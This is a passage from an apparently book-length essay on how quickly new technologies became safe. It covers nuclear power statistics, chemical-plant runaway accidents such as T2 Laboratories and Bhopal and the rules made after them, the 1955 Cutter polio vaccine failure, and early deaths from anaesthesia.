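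American policy has turned back towards growth. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed orders that, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, aim to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. One order told the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a non-profit that favours energy innovation, has compared the changes with earlier attempts to reform the commission. Existing plants still perform well. The NRC gave 90 of 95 reactors its top rating for 2025 and the other five its second-highest, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Those ratings are little help in predicting how new designs will behave, since most of those designs have no commercial operating record.

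### The four dates

| | American nuclear power |
|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1942 |
| First routine public use | 1957–60 |
| First effective safety institution | 1979, although federal licensing began in the 1950s |
| Accident rate down to a tenth | Not yet demonstrable; unplanned shutdowns by about 1995 |

A stricter first date would be 1951, when an experimental reactor in Idaho first generated electricity. The second covers the period from Shippingport to the first commercial plants. INPO, founded 22 years after Shippingport opened, is the first institution for which there is clear evidence that it changed how operators worked across the industry.

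The last date is uncertain because there have been few accidents. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another accident as serious. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the accident rate is about one in 1,500 reactor-years, compared with one accident in the first 400 or so. Risk has probably fallen at least threefold, and perhaps much more. The present fleet would have to run for about 80 more years without such an accident to demonstrate a tenfold fall by experience alone.

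## Chemical plants: why a safe flask can become an unsafe reactor

A chemist who makes a new product in a flask may never notice how much heat the reaction gives off, because the heat escapes through the glass. In a production vessel, the same reaction can heat itself until the vessel bursts. Unlike nuclear engineers in the 1960s, who had to guess how large plants would behave, chemical engineers can usually calculate the danger in advance if someone has measured the reaction's heat.

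### Heat and size

A reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. A 10,000-litre reactor with the same shape as a 1-litre flask is about 21.5 times as tall and wide. It has 10,000 times the volume but only about 464 times the wall area, so each litre has less than 5% as much wall to cool it.

| Volume | Wall area, compared with the flask | Wall area per litre, compared with the flask |
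|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 1 | 1 |
| 100 litres | 21.5 | 1/4.6 |
| 1,000 litres | 100 | 1/10 |
| 10,000 litres | 464 | 1/21.5 |

The Chemical Engineer's *Safety by Design* attributes most of the risks of scale-up to changes in heat loss. The heat loss through a wall equals U × A × (T − Tc), where A is the wall's area, T is the temperature of the mixture, Tc is the temperature of the coolant and U measures how easily heat passes between them. Heat loss therefore rises linearly as the mixture warms. Heat production, however, rises exponentially, according to a bulletin on such accidents from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). A common rule of thumb is that a reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C rise in temperature.

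Suppose the mixture in the flask settles half a degree above the temperature of its coolant, a difference that few chemists would notice. The large reactor has 1/21.5 as much wall per litre, so it needs a difference of about 11°C to lose the same heat per litre. But a mixture that much hotter reacts about twice as fast, so it needs a difference of about 22°C. At that temperature it reacts more than four times as fast as it did in the flask, and needs a difference of nearly 50°C. Cooling never balances the heat from the reaction, and the result is thermal runaway, in which the mixture keeps getting hotter until the ingredients run out or the vessel fails.

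Slides from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Technical Process Safety Seminar* show the same thing on a graph. The curve for heat production crosses the straight line for heat removal at two temperatures. At the lower one, the reactor is stable because a small rise in temperature increases cooling more than heating. Above the higher one, the reaction runs away. Reducing the cooling area flattens the line until the two crossing points merge and then disappear. For a reaction that doubles in speed every 10°C, a balance between heating and cooling is unstable if the mixture is more than about 14°C hotter than the coolant.

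Engineers can get around this limit by putting cooling coils inside the vessel, pumping the mixture through an external cooler, or adding one ingredient slowly so that it never builds up. Large reactors can therefore be run safely, but their designers have to supply cooling that the flask got without extra equipment.

### Pilot plants and calorimeters

Before building a full production line, companies often build a small version called a pilot plant. It can reveal poor mixing, corrosion, impurities and operator mistakes, but it is a less reliable test of cooling. A 100-litre pilot reactor has 4.6 times as much wall area per litre to carry away heat as a 10,000-litre one, so a reaction that stays under control in the pilot plant can run away at full scale.

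A calorimeter, which measures the heat a reaction releases, fills much of this gap. Dividing the heat released per kilogram by the mixture's heat capacity gives the temperature rise if all cooling fails. For example, a mixture that releases 400 kilojoules per kilogram and needs 2 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by 1°C will heat itself by 200°C. The designer can then check whether another reaction starts within that range. Some calorimeters prevent nearly all heat loss, so a small sample behaves like the middle of a large vessel. These tests cost little compared with a plant, but they help only if someone thinks to test temperatures the process is not supposed to reach.

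### T2 Laboratories

The owners of T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, did not run such tests. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate, reconstructed the resulting accident in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

Neither the chemist nor the chemical engineer who founded T2 had worked with reactive processes. In 2000 and 2001, the chemist made about 110 test batches of a fuel additive in a one-litre glass reactor, which sometimes needed heating but never cooling. The company then bought a used 2,450-gallon reactor, about 9,300 times larger. There is no record of an intermediate stage. If the two reactors had been the same shape, the larger one would have had about 1/21 as much wall area per litre for removing heat.

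Production started in January 2004, and the first batch heated up unexpectedly. T2 added cooling to that step and carried on. The fifth batch ran away, and the tenth also became hotter than expected. The owners changed the recipe for each of the first ten batches, so they could not isolate the cause. After the eleventh, the engineer told investors that full-scale production had begun successfully. In July 2005, T2 increased the batch size by a third, starting with the 42nd batch. More material meant more energy and probably different cooling needs, but the CSB found no record of a new safety analysis. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises companies to consider the effect of scale before increasing quantities, in its leaflet *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*.

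City water cooled the reactor through a single supply pipe, with no emergency backup. T2 used the cooling system's parts until they broke, and a drain valve had already failed at least once. Earlier operating procedures had told staff what to do if cooling failed, but the procedures in use in 2007 did not.

On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the operator reported a cooling problem and sent for the owners. Ten minutes later the reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. It killed four people, including the engineer, and injured 32, of whom 28 worked at neighbouring businesses. Debris landed up to a mile away. The blast also destroyed the office of a trucking company whose staff had left early for the holidays.

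Investigators could not establish which part of the cooling system had failed. But their laboratory heated the same mixture in sealed cells and found a second, far more violent reaction that began just above 390°F. The chemist's tests had never exceeded 380°F. Once the second reaction started, pressure rose at about 32,000 psi a minute and burst the cells.

T2's reactor had a disc designed to break and release excess pressure, but the engineer had apparently sized it for normal operation. The disc was set to break at 400 psi, and the CSB concluded that at this setting a disc of any size would probably have been useless against the second reaction. A setting of 75 psi would probably have released the pressure early enough to prevent that reaction.

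The years of production before the explosion were weak evidence of safety. Even if all 164 batches between the tenth and the last had gone perfectly, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 55, by the rule of three. T2 was making three batches a week by the end, so that rate would mean an explosion about every four months. The three overheated batches were much better evidence about the risk, but the owners treated each as a problem with the recipe.

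The same mistakes had already caused accidents elsewhere. The CSB had investigated four earlier runaways in which companies failed to recognise the hazard. Those four accidents and T2 killed ten people in total. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* found very similar causes across cases, including poor understanding of the chemistry and inadequate cooling. One reason is that many engineers had never learned about reactive hazards. A 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments, cited by the CSB, found that only 11% required a course in process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The board asked the profession to add reactive hazards to the curriculum, and the accreditation body later did so.

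### From the laboratory bench to Oppau

Moving from bench to factory can also go well, as the early history of synthetic ammonia shows. In July 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed the German company BASF an apparatus that made ammonia drop by drop from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. BASF opened a factory at Oppau in September 1913. In between, Carl Bosch's engineers found that their larger steel reactors burst after about 80 hours because hot hydrogen had made the metal brittle, a problem that Haber's short runs could not have revealed. Bosch solved it with a soft iron lining and small holes in the outer shell that let the hydrogen escape. BASF had put its test reactors behind strong walls, so it could learn from these failures safely.

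The disaster at Oppau began in the fertilizer store. The fertilizer hardened in storage, and workers broke it up with small explosive charges, which they had reportedly done about 20,000 times without trouble. On 21 September 1921, part of the store exploded, killing between 500 and 600 people. The factory had recently changed how it dried the fertilizer, and later investigators suspect that this made some of it easier to set off. If so, most of the earlier blasting had been done on a different material. Explosions of related fertilizers or their ingredients later killed hundreds of people at Texas City in 1947 and more than 200 in Beirut in 2020.

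### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

Chemical plants grew rapidly after the Second World War, and three accidents in just over ten years changed how governments regulated them.

At Flixborough in England, workers found a crack in one of six large reactors connected in a row. Managers removed the cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. The plant had no qualified mechanical engineer at the time, and the people who designed the pipe drew it in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated the forces on it or tested it at the pressure it might have to withstand. It held for about two months, then gave way on 1 June 1974 and released a cloud of flammable vapour, which exploded and killed 28 people. It was a Saturday, and the death toll would probably have been much higher on a weekday.

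Operators at a factory near Seveso in Italy stopped a batch partway through and left for the weekend. They had turned off the stirrer and thought the mixture was cool enough to be safe, but heat left in the upper wall of the vessel warmed the surface and started a slow reaction. More than six hours later, on 10 July 1976, the reaction ran out of control and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Nobody died immediately. About 200 people, many of them children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than 700. Residents and officials did not learn what had been released until days later.

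The worst accident happened at Bhopal, India, on the night of 2–3 December 1984. Water entered a storage tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides, and started a runaway reaction. The tank's refrigeration was off, and the equipment meant to absorb or burn escaping gas was either out of service or too small. Gas drifted over the surrounding neighbourhoods while people slept. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, other estimates exceed 15,000, and more than half a million people were injured. Union Carbide, the American company that controlled the plant's owner, blamed sabotage, but most other investigators pointed to poor maintenance and design.

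Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, concluded from Bhopal that the plant should have stored less of the chemical that leaked, an intermediate that was useful but not essential to keep in stock. He had argued since the 1970s that the best protection was to keep less of a dangerous material on site, because "what you don't have, can't leak".

### Hazard studies and control of changes

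Engineers at ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team that includes designers and operators reviews a plant's drawings one section at a time. It combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure to identify possible deviations, such as "reverse flow". The team then asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and whether existing safeguards are enough.

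If T2 had studied its reactor this way, asking about "no flow" in the cooling pipe would have led directly to the missing backup. Asking about "more temperature" would have raised the question of what happened above 380°F, which only a laboratory test could answer. One of T2's consultants had recommended a HAZOP, but the CSB found no evidence that the company ever carried one out. The method still depends on what the team knows, and a team that has never heard of a second reaction may accept a wrong answer. The study is also worth little if the plant no longer matches the drawings.

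Management of change is meant to keep the plant consistent with the study. Before anyone alters equipment, materials or procedures, even temporarily, a qualified person must review the effect in writing. Such a review would have caught the pipe at Flixborough and the larger batches at T2. It is hard to decide what counts as a change. A new reactor clearly does, but the gradual loss of experienced staff can matter as much, and few companies review it.

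### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Community adopted the Seveso Directive in 1982. It required companies that held large amounts of dangerous substances to identify their hazards, prepare emergency plans and report major accidents, and it required authorities to tell neighbours about the risks. Revisions in 1996 and 2012 added requirements for safety management and limits on building near hazardous sites.

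In the United States, Congress responded to Bhopal with a law on emergency planning in 1986 and changes to the Clean Air Act in 1990. The 1990 law created the CSB and led to two main rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992 to protect workers. The standard requires hazard studies, written procedures, training and management of change. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996 to protect people outside the plant.

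Both rules apply mainly to listed chemicals and to large quantities of flammable ones. T2 used none of the listed chemicals, and OSHA's tests showed that the mixture that exploded did not meet its definition of a flammable liquid, so neither rule covered the step that killed four people. In a 2002 study, the CSB had already counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals between 1980 and mid-2001. These accidents killed 108 people, and more than half involved substances outside both rules. The CSB recommended that the two agencies extend their coverage, but by its account neither had fully done so by 2009. Lists are easy to enforce, but reactivity depends on what a company mixes and how hot it gets, so chemicals that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

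### Did the rules reduce accidents?

The evidence is surprisingly thin for an industry this old. The EPA counted about 1,500 accidents at plants under its programme in 2004–13, or roughly 150 a year, and a little under 500 in 2016–20, or roughly 100 a year. The number of covered plants fell much less, so the accident rate per plant probably fell by roughly a quarter to a third. But companies report these accidents themselves, plants that leave the programme drop out of the count, and there is no comparable series from before the rules. Better technology or changes in production could also explain part of the fall.

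European figures are less encouraging. Companies have reported roughly 30 major accidents a year from about 12,000 sites, or one a year for every 400 sites, with no clear long-term decline. The comparison is difficult here too, because the European Union gained members and changed its definitions.

Ordinary injury statistics are a poor measure of process safety, since they mostly record falls, cuts and similar accidents. BP's refinery at Texas City had a low rate of such injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005. An independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken the low injury rate for evidence that its processes were safe.

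American data are poor partly because nobody collected them. Congress told the CSB in 1990 to require companies to report serious chemical releases, but the board issued the rule only in 2020, after losing a lawsuit. Accident rates are also hard to compare because chemical companies have no agreed unit of exposure, such as the number of flights for airlines. One plant may run a single reaction continuously for years, while another may run hundreds of different batches.

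It is reasonable to believe that hazard studies and management of change prevent accidents, because investigators keep finding disasters that these practices would have stopped, though nobody has shown how much they reduce accidents. A tenfold improvement like aviation's is possible for well-run plants, but the published counts do not show one across the industry.

### How companies forget

Kletz thought that even good rules would fail if people forgot the reasons for them. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he argued that only people have memories, not organisations. After a serious accident, a company changes its equipment or procedures. Ten years later, most of the staff have moved on and nobody remembers what a safeguard was for, so someone removes it because it seems expensive or inconvenient. The accident then happens again, sometimes at the same site.

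Kletz recommended writing the reason for each rule beside it, retelling old accidents to new staff and periodically checking that past recommendations were still in force. T2's missing instructions for loss of cooling fit this pattern of lost safety knowledge, although the company had been in production for less than four years. A company can therefore lose safety knowledge well before its founders leave. Kletz based his argument on long experience and many case histories rather than measurements, and later research on organisational forgetting has tried to measure the effect.

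### An investigator under threat

A national investigator can preserve some of the lessons that companies forget. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which began work in 1998, has spent much of the past decade facing closure. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending its funding and starting to close it within months, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). Congress refused and in January 2026 approved $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The president then proposed $0 for the following year, and the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* repeats that figure.

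On 26 May 2026 a 900,000-gallon chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Investigators have since found that an inspection contractor judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed, according to Scripps News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, noted that investigations usually take six to 18 months, so the board investigating the rupture could run out of money before it finished. Only two of the board's five seats were filled.

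The White House told Sherwood that the CSB duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA and that its independence from the president was unconstitutional. Both agencies can investigate chemical accidents, but they mainly look for violations of their own rules, and T2 showed that the rules can be the problem. Some of the industry also wants to keep the board. The Chlorine Institute, which represents chlorine producers, told The Spokesman-Review that it was "deeply concerned" by the plan.

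In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would cut the board's budget to $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. A stopgap law extended current federal spending until 11 December, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

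Even with full funding, the CSB can only recommend changes. In October 2026 it announced that the owner of an Ohio resin plant, where an explosion killed a worker in 2021, had not acted on its recommendations. The company had not answered the board's letters, including one sent after the company pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the accident, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026). OSHA and the EPA have been much slower than the FAA to turn an investigator's findings into orders, and chemical plants differ so much that one order would rarely fit them all.

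### The four dates

| | Chemical plants, dated from synthetic ammonia |
|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1909 |
| First routine public use | 1913 |
| First effective safety institution | 1970s in leading companies; 1982 in European law; 1992 in American rules |
| Accident rate down to a tenth | Not shown; no continuous series |

Other chemical industries are older, but ammonia is a convenient starting point because it was among the first products that chemists moved from the bench to large-scale, continuous high-pressure production. Commercial production began four years after the demonstration, but Europe didn't adopt a common law on major accidents until 73 years after it, and the United States didn't adopt a national process-safety standard until 83 years after it.

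The industry-wide dates also don't show how often the gap between a working demonstration and safe operation reopens. Every new process has its own heat, impurities and side reactions, so a company can be in the position of an early manufacturer even in a century-old industry. T2 had an explosion about seven years after its first test batches, although other engineers had long known how to prevent one.

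## The polio vaccine of 1955: a manufacturing failure repaired in weeks

Like T2's fuel additive, the first successful polio vaccine was easier to make safely in a laboratory than in a factory. But the 1955 manufacturing failure became known within two weeks of the vaccine's licence, and American health officials had stricter safety rules in force a month later.

Most people who caught the polio virus never noticed. *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, by the government statisticians Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, cites an estimate of one paralytic case for every 710 infections. Even so, summer epidemics paralysed thousands of American children. Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, grew the virus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formaldehyde. The dead virus could not infect people but still prompted the body to make antibodies. Salk's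 trials in people began in 1952, according to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists.

### The 1954 field trial

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that backed Salk's work, organised a trial in 1954 to test whether the vaccine prevented polio. The trial included 1.8 million children in the first three grades of school, about 423,000 of whom received the full course of vaccine.

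Meier, in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, explains why the trial had to be so large. Polio struck about 50 in every 100,000 people a year. With 40,000 children in each group, there would be about 20 cases among the unvaccinated and 10 among the vaccinated if the vaccine halved the risk. Chance could easily produce that difference. Comparing one year with the next would not have worked either, because cases had fallen by more than two-thirds between 1931 and 1932 without any vaccine.

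The foundation first planned to vaccinate second-grade volunteers and compare them with all first and third graders. Some health departments objected that doctors would know who had received the vaccine, which might influence uncertain diagnoses. Families who volunteered also tended to be richer and better educated than those who did not. About half the areas therefore ran a stricter trial, in which volunteers were randomly given either the vaccine or a placebo. Neither the families nor the doctors knew which a child had received until experts had classified every case.

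| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas: vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas: placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Other areas: vaccinated second grade | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Other areas: first and third grades | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |

*Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* reported that the vaccine was 72% effective against paralysis in areas that used a placebo and 62% effective in areas without one. The second figure is probably too low because the comparison group included children whose parents had not volunteered them. These children got polio less often even without the vaccine, perhaps because more of them were already immune.

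The trial found no sign that the vaccine had caused polio. If it caused no paralysis in 423,000 children, the upper bound on that risk is about 1 in 140,000 by the rule of three. But this result applied only to vaccine made and tested in the same way as the trial vaccine.

### What changed after the trial

The foundation had supervised the trial vaccine closely. Each batch had to pass safety tests at the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control before it could be used. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six batches failed the government's tests and another two failed the manufacturer's. The foundation delayed the trial by four weeks while companies made more batches and Salk finished injecting 7,500 local children. It then used vaccine from only the two largest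 producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, made batches that passed the tests, but no child in the trial received them.

The commercial vaccine also differed slightly from the one used in the trial. The trial vaccine's preservative had weakened some batches, so companies left it out. The government laboratory considered the new version technically a different product and asked for more data before licensing it.

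On 12 April 1955 the trial's director, Thomas Francis, announced the results. The same day, government consultants unanimously recommended approval and the government licensed six companies. It could act quickly because the companies had been sending in samples and records since January. By the end of the next day, it had released 13 batches, four of them from Cutter.

Triple testing had ended with the trial. The government laboratory released most commercial batches after checking the manufacturer's records. It completed its own cell-culture tests for live virus on about half the batches and monkey tests on six. The records described only the batches that companies wanted to sell, so officials could not see how many others had failed. A high failure rate at a plant would have been a reason to doubt the batches that passed.

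### The straight line

Each batch began as a virus mixture so concentrated that half a cubic centimetre (cc) could infect cells even after a millionfold dilution. In a worked example by Cornfield and colleagues, formaldehyde then cut the live virus about 250-fold a day, and after two and a half days too little remained for the routine test to measure.

These measurements formed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Salk assumed that the line would continue. By the sixth day, it implied one infectious dose in every 125,000 litres. Salk and his colleagues wrote that treating the virus for three times as long as it took to reach the limit of measurement "guarantees absolute safety". They were extrapolating beyond what they could measure, as reactor designers would a decade later.

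The line stays straight only if formaldehyde reaches all the virus equally, and fragments of monkey tissue can shield some of it. If they protected one infectious dose in every 100 million, the measurements for the first two and a half days would look almost exactly as they would with no shielding. The curve would then level off at one infectious dose in every 50 cc, however long the treatment lasted. Each injection was 1 cc, so about one child in 50 would be exposed to live virus.

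Cornfield and colleagues examined 29 curves from one manufacturer. In 26 of them, the virus died more slowly as treatment went on than a straight line would predict. They also compared the early curves of 12 batches that later failed a test for live virus with those of 17 that passed, and found no difference that could have predicted the failures.

All five companies that made the early vaccine had trouble reproducing Salk's line from a five-page recipe, according to Gavi's *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*. Treanor's review of the same book, *The Cutter Incident* (2006), lists other causes of the outbreak, including insensitive safety tests and an extremely virulent strain of one type of virus. A switch to glass filters for cleaning the mixture before treatment had seemed trivial but turned out to matter enormously. Management of change is meant to catch this kind of alteration in a chemical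 plant.

### What a sample can miss

Testers can examine only part of a batch, because the test uses up the vaccine. If live virus particles are scattered at random with an average of m per litre, the chance that a sample of v litres contains none is e^(−mv). A 1,000-litre batch with an average of one live particle per 10 litres would contain about 100, but a half-litre sample would have about a 95% chance of containing none (e^(−0.1 × 0.5)).

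The revised rules required two half-litre tests of each type of virus and a 1.5-litre test of the final mixture. The table assumes the same level of contamination throughout and a test that detects every particle in the sample.

| Live particles | Chance that half a litre misses them | Chance that 2.5 litres miss them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 litres | 95% | 78% |
| 1 per litre | 61% | 8% |
| 5 per litre | 8% | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

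Larger samples catch moderate contamination but still miss most cases of very light contamination. Cornfield and colleagues proposed using the manufacturer's record as well. If testers check 4.5 litres from each batch and release a batch only when it belongs to a run of 20 that all test clean, they can be about 99% confident that fewer than 5 in 100,000 doses contain live virus.

Small samples probably don't fully explain what happened at Cutter. Offit (2005) estimates in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* that 70,000 people developed mild polio from the company's vaccine. If that is roughly right, some batches contained so much live virus that a half-litre sample would almost always have included some, and the tests must sometimes have failed to detect it. One suggestion at the time was that formaldehyde hardened the material around the virus, which kept it from infecting cells in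 the laboratory until enzymes in a living body freed it. Cornfield and colleagues knew of no evidence for or against this.

### The toll

About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted these cases:

| Group | Polio cases | Paralytic | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 61 | 5 |
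| Their families | 105 | 80 | 4 |
| Other contacts | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 204 | 158 | 11 |

More than half the victims had not received the vaccine. They caught the virus from vaccinated people, many of whom probably had no symptoms.

Langmuir and colleagues expected small corrections to their count, and later totals do differ. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine, while *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead. These differences do not change the scale of the disaster. Including contacts of vaccinated people, the vaccine paralysed about 40 people for every 100,000 who received it, close to the natural risk for a young child in the trial areas over the whole of 1954.

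The harm was concentrated in a few batches. Two batches sent to school clinics, used for 44,000 injections, accounted for 67 cases among recipients and their contacts, or about 152 cases per 100,000 injections. Most of the other school batches had rates of 12 to 15 per 100,000, and two had no cases.

### Forty-four days

| Date in 1955 | Event | Days since licence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Government licenses six companies | 0 |
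| 25 April | Officials learn of a paralysed child in Chicago | 13 |
| 27 April | Cutter recalls its vaccine at the government's request | 15 |
| 28 April | National polio surveillance unit opens | 16 |
| 7 May | Surgeon General recommends suspending all polio vaccination | 25 |
| 13 May | Officials clear the first existing vaccine for renewed use | 31 |
| 26 May | Revised testing rules take effect | 44 |

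Officials knew of only six cases when they asked for the recall. But polio was rare in April in some of the places where these occurred, the children had fallen ill about a week after their injections, and paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. Cutter notified all its distributors in less than an hour.

Other companies' vaccine stayed in use at first, and on 29 and 30 April a panel of leading experts unanimously supported continuing with it. A smaller group met the following week, and this time the companies also supplied records of their failed batches, which regulators had never required. These showed that live virus had often survived past the point at which, according to Salk's line, it should have been gone. The group suggested pausing injections until scientists had visited every plant, and the Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, paused them the next day.

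The Public Health Service had helped prepare the vaccine's standards and had released the contaminated batches, so it was not an independent investigator. In its June report, it nevertheless acknowledged that its paperwork had left out essential data. Surgeon General Leonard Scheele said there was no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners, according to Time's *Medicine Cutter Verdict*. A jury later found that the company had not been negligent but still had to pay, because its product had not been safe for its intended use.

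The surveillance unit, in Atlanta, collected reports from every state and worked with more than 40 laboratories. It sorted cases by vaccine batch number so that it could notice when cases hundreds of miles apart came from the same batch. This also led it to suspect one batch from another company, Wyeth, although repeated tests never found live virus in it. In June the government replaced its small vaccine laboratory with a larger Division of Biologics Standards, and later posted a scientist to each manufacturer's plant.

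The suspension also did harm by leaving many children unvaccinated. By late summer only 6.5 million had received the vaccine, instead of the planned 20 million. In New York State outside the city, paralytic polio that season was about five times as common among unvaccinated children as among vaccinated ones. That comparison was not randomised, but it is consistent with the trial's finding that the vaccine worked.

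### Why the repair was quick

Paralysis appeared within days or weeks of an injection, so Cutter recalled its vaccine after only 15 days on the market. Batch numbers let investigators separate dangerous vaccine from the rest. The government could stop supply from all the manufacturers, of which there were only six, whereas nobody in Victorian Britain had the power to shut down 100,000 boilers.

The fault also lay in production, so manufacturers could keep the vaccine and change how they made and tested it. RotaShield's harm came from the vaccine itself, so although its use stopped quickly, replacing it took years.

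### SV40

These advantages did not help detect another contaminant in the same vaccine. In 1960 the researchers Ben Sweet and Maurice Hilleman discovered a monkey virus, now called SV40, in the kidney cells that companies used to grow polio virus. Some SV40 had survived the formaldehyde in Salk's vaccine, and more was in the live oral vaccine then replacing it. The virus caused cancer in newborn hamsters.

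Polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 stayed in use from 1955 to 1963. *Thirty-five year mortality following receipt of SV40-contaminated polio vaccine* estimates that 100 million or more Americans received it, at least 250 times as many as received Cutter's vaccine. Safety testers in 1955 checked for live polio virus, and nobody yet knew that SV40 existed.

Follow-up has been mostly reassuring. An American study, summarised in Relias Media's *Contamination of IPV with Oncogenic Simian 40 Virus*, found no increase in the brain, bone and lung-lining cancers that researchers had suspected. *Mesothelioma mortality in Europe* found that rates of lung-lining cancer were no higher in seven countries that had used contaminated vaccine than in three that had not. But some laboratories have reported fragments of SV40 DNA in human tumours. According to *Simian virus 40 in humans*, a committee of the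 US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence was "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link.

A large effect on cancer rates would probably have shown up by now, but researchers cannot exclude a small one. They rarely know who received contaminated vaccine or how much live SV40 it contained, and cancer can take decades to develop. The harm from Cutter's vaccine was easier to trace because the injury was distinctive and appeared soon after exposure, and researchers could compare its victims with millions of children who had received other companies' vaccine. A cancer caused by SV40 would look much like any other, and nearly everyone in that generation had been vaccinated, leaving few people for comparison.

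Even the remedy involved luck. Manufacturers switched to cells from African green monkeys, which were free of SV40. More than 20 years later, researchers found that those cells could carry a relative of HIV, according to *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, though that strain does not infect people.

### The four dates

| | Salk's polio vaccine |
|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1952 |
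| First routine public use | April 1955 |
| First effective safety institution | April to June 1955, although federal control of vaccines began in 1902 |
| Accident rate down to a tenth | By the end of 1955 for live polio virus; SV40 remained until 1963 |

In the spring of 1955, vaccine from all manufacturers combined paralysed about 3 people for every 100,000 vaccinated, including contacts of those vaccinated. Between the revision of the rules in May and the end of the year, officials released another 37.5 million cc, which caused no known cases. At the spring's rate, using even half of that amount would have caused more than 500 paralytic cases. Companies improved production while the government improved testing, so the record does not show which mattered more.

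The three-year gap also depends on counting from Salk's vaccine. Doctors had used two earlier polio vaccines in the 1930s, until evidence emerged that at least one of them caused paralysis. The gap is about twenty years if we count from those. Polio vaccination also still carried some risk after 1955. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally regained its strength, and in the United States it paralysed about one person for every 2.4 million doses until the country returned to killed vaccine in 2000.

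## Anaesthesia: a long delay followed by rapid improvement

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and the man felt little pain while a surgeon removed a growth from his neck. European hospitals were using ether within months. Deaths from anaesthesia followed almost at once and took well over a century to become rare.

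Ann Parkinson died in Lincolnshire in March 1847, two days after receiving ether. Chloroform came into use that November, and on 28 January 1848 Hannah Greener became the first British patient to die from it, according to *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics*. Greener was having a toenail removed. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (1999) notes that the doctor had no way to monitor her except perhaps by feeling her pulse.

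Chloroform was more pleasant to breathe than ether and did not catch fire, but it took more skill to use safely. An 1871 report put the death rate at 1 in 2,723 with chloroform and 1 in 23,704 with ether, yet doctors still used chloroform well into the twentieth century. *Ratio of Deaths from Chloroform* includes an 1867 letter from a visiting American doctor, who found that most London surgeons thought the risk was only about 1 in 17,000, and complained that "they hate statistics". Their attitude was partly understandable, because before antiseptics about 30% of amputation patients died, so the anaesthetic added little to the danger.

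Late in the century, the *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia* counted 20 deaths, or about 1 in 2,600, among 51,846 anaesthetics given in one year, mostly in Germany. Chloroform accounted for 17 of the deaths.

### More deaths than polio

Beecher and Todd (1954), in *Study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients anaesthetised at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They attributed one death to anaesthesia for every 1,560 patients, or about 384 in all. They estimated that anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many Americans as polio did in 1952.

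This rate was higher than the German one of sixty years earlier, but anaesthesia had not necessarily become more dangerous. Surgeons were now operating on much sicker patients, and Beecher and Todd included deaths to which anaesthesia had only contributed. Even so, the figures don't show a large improvement.

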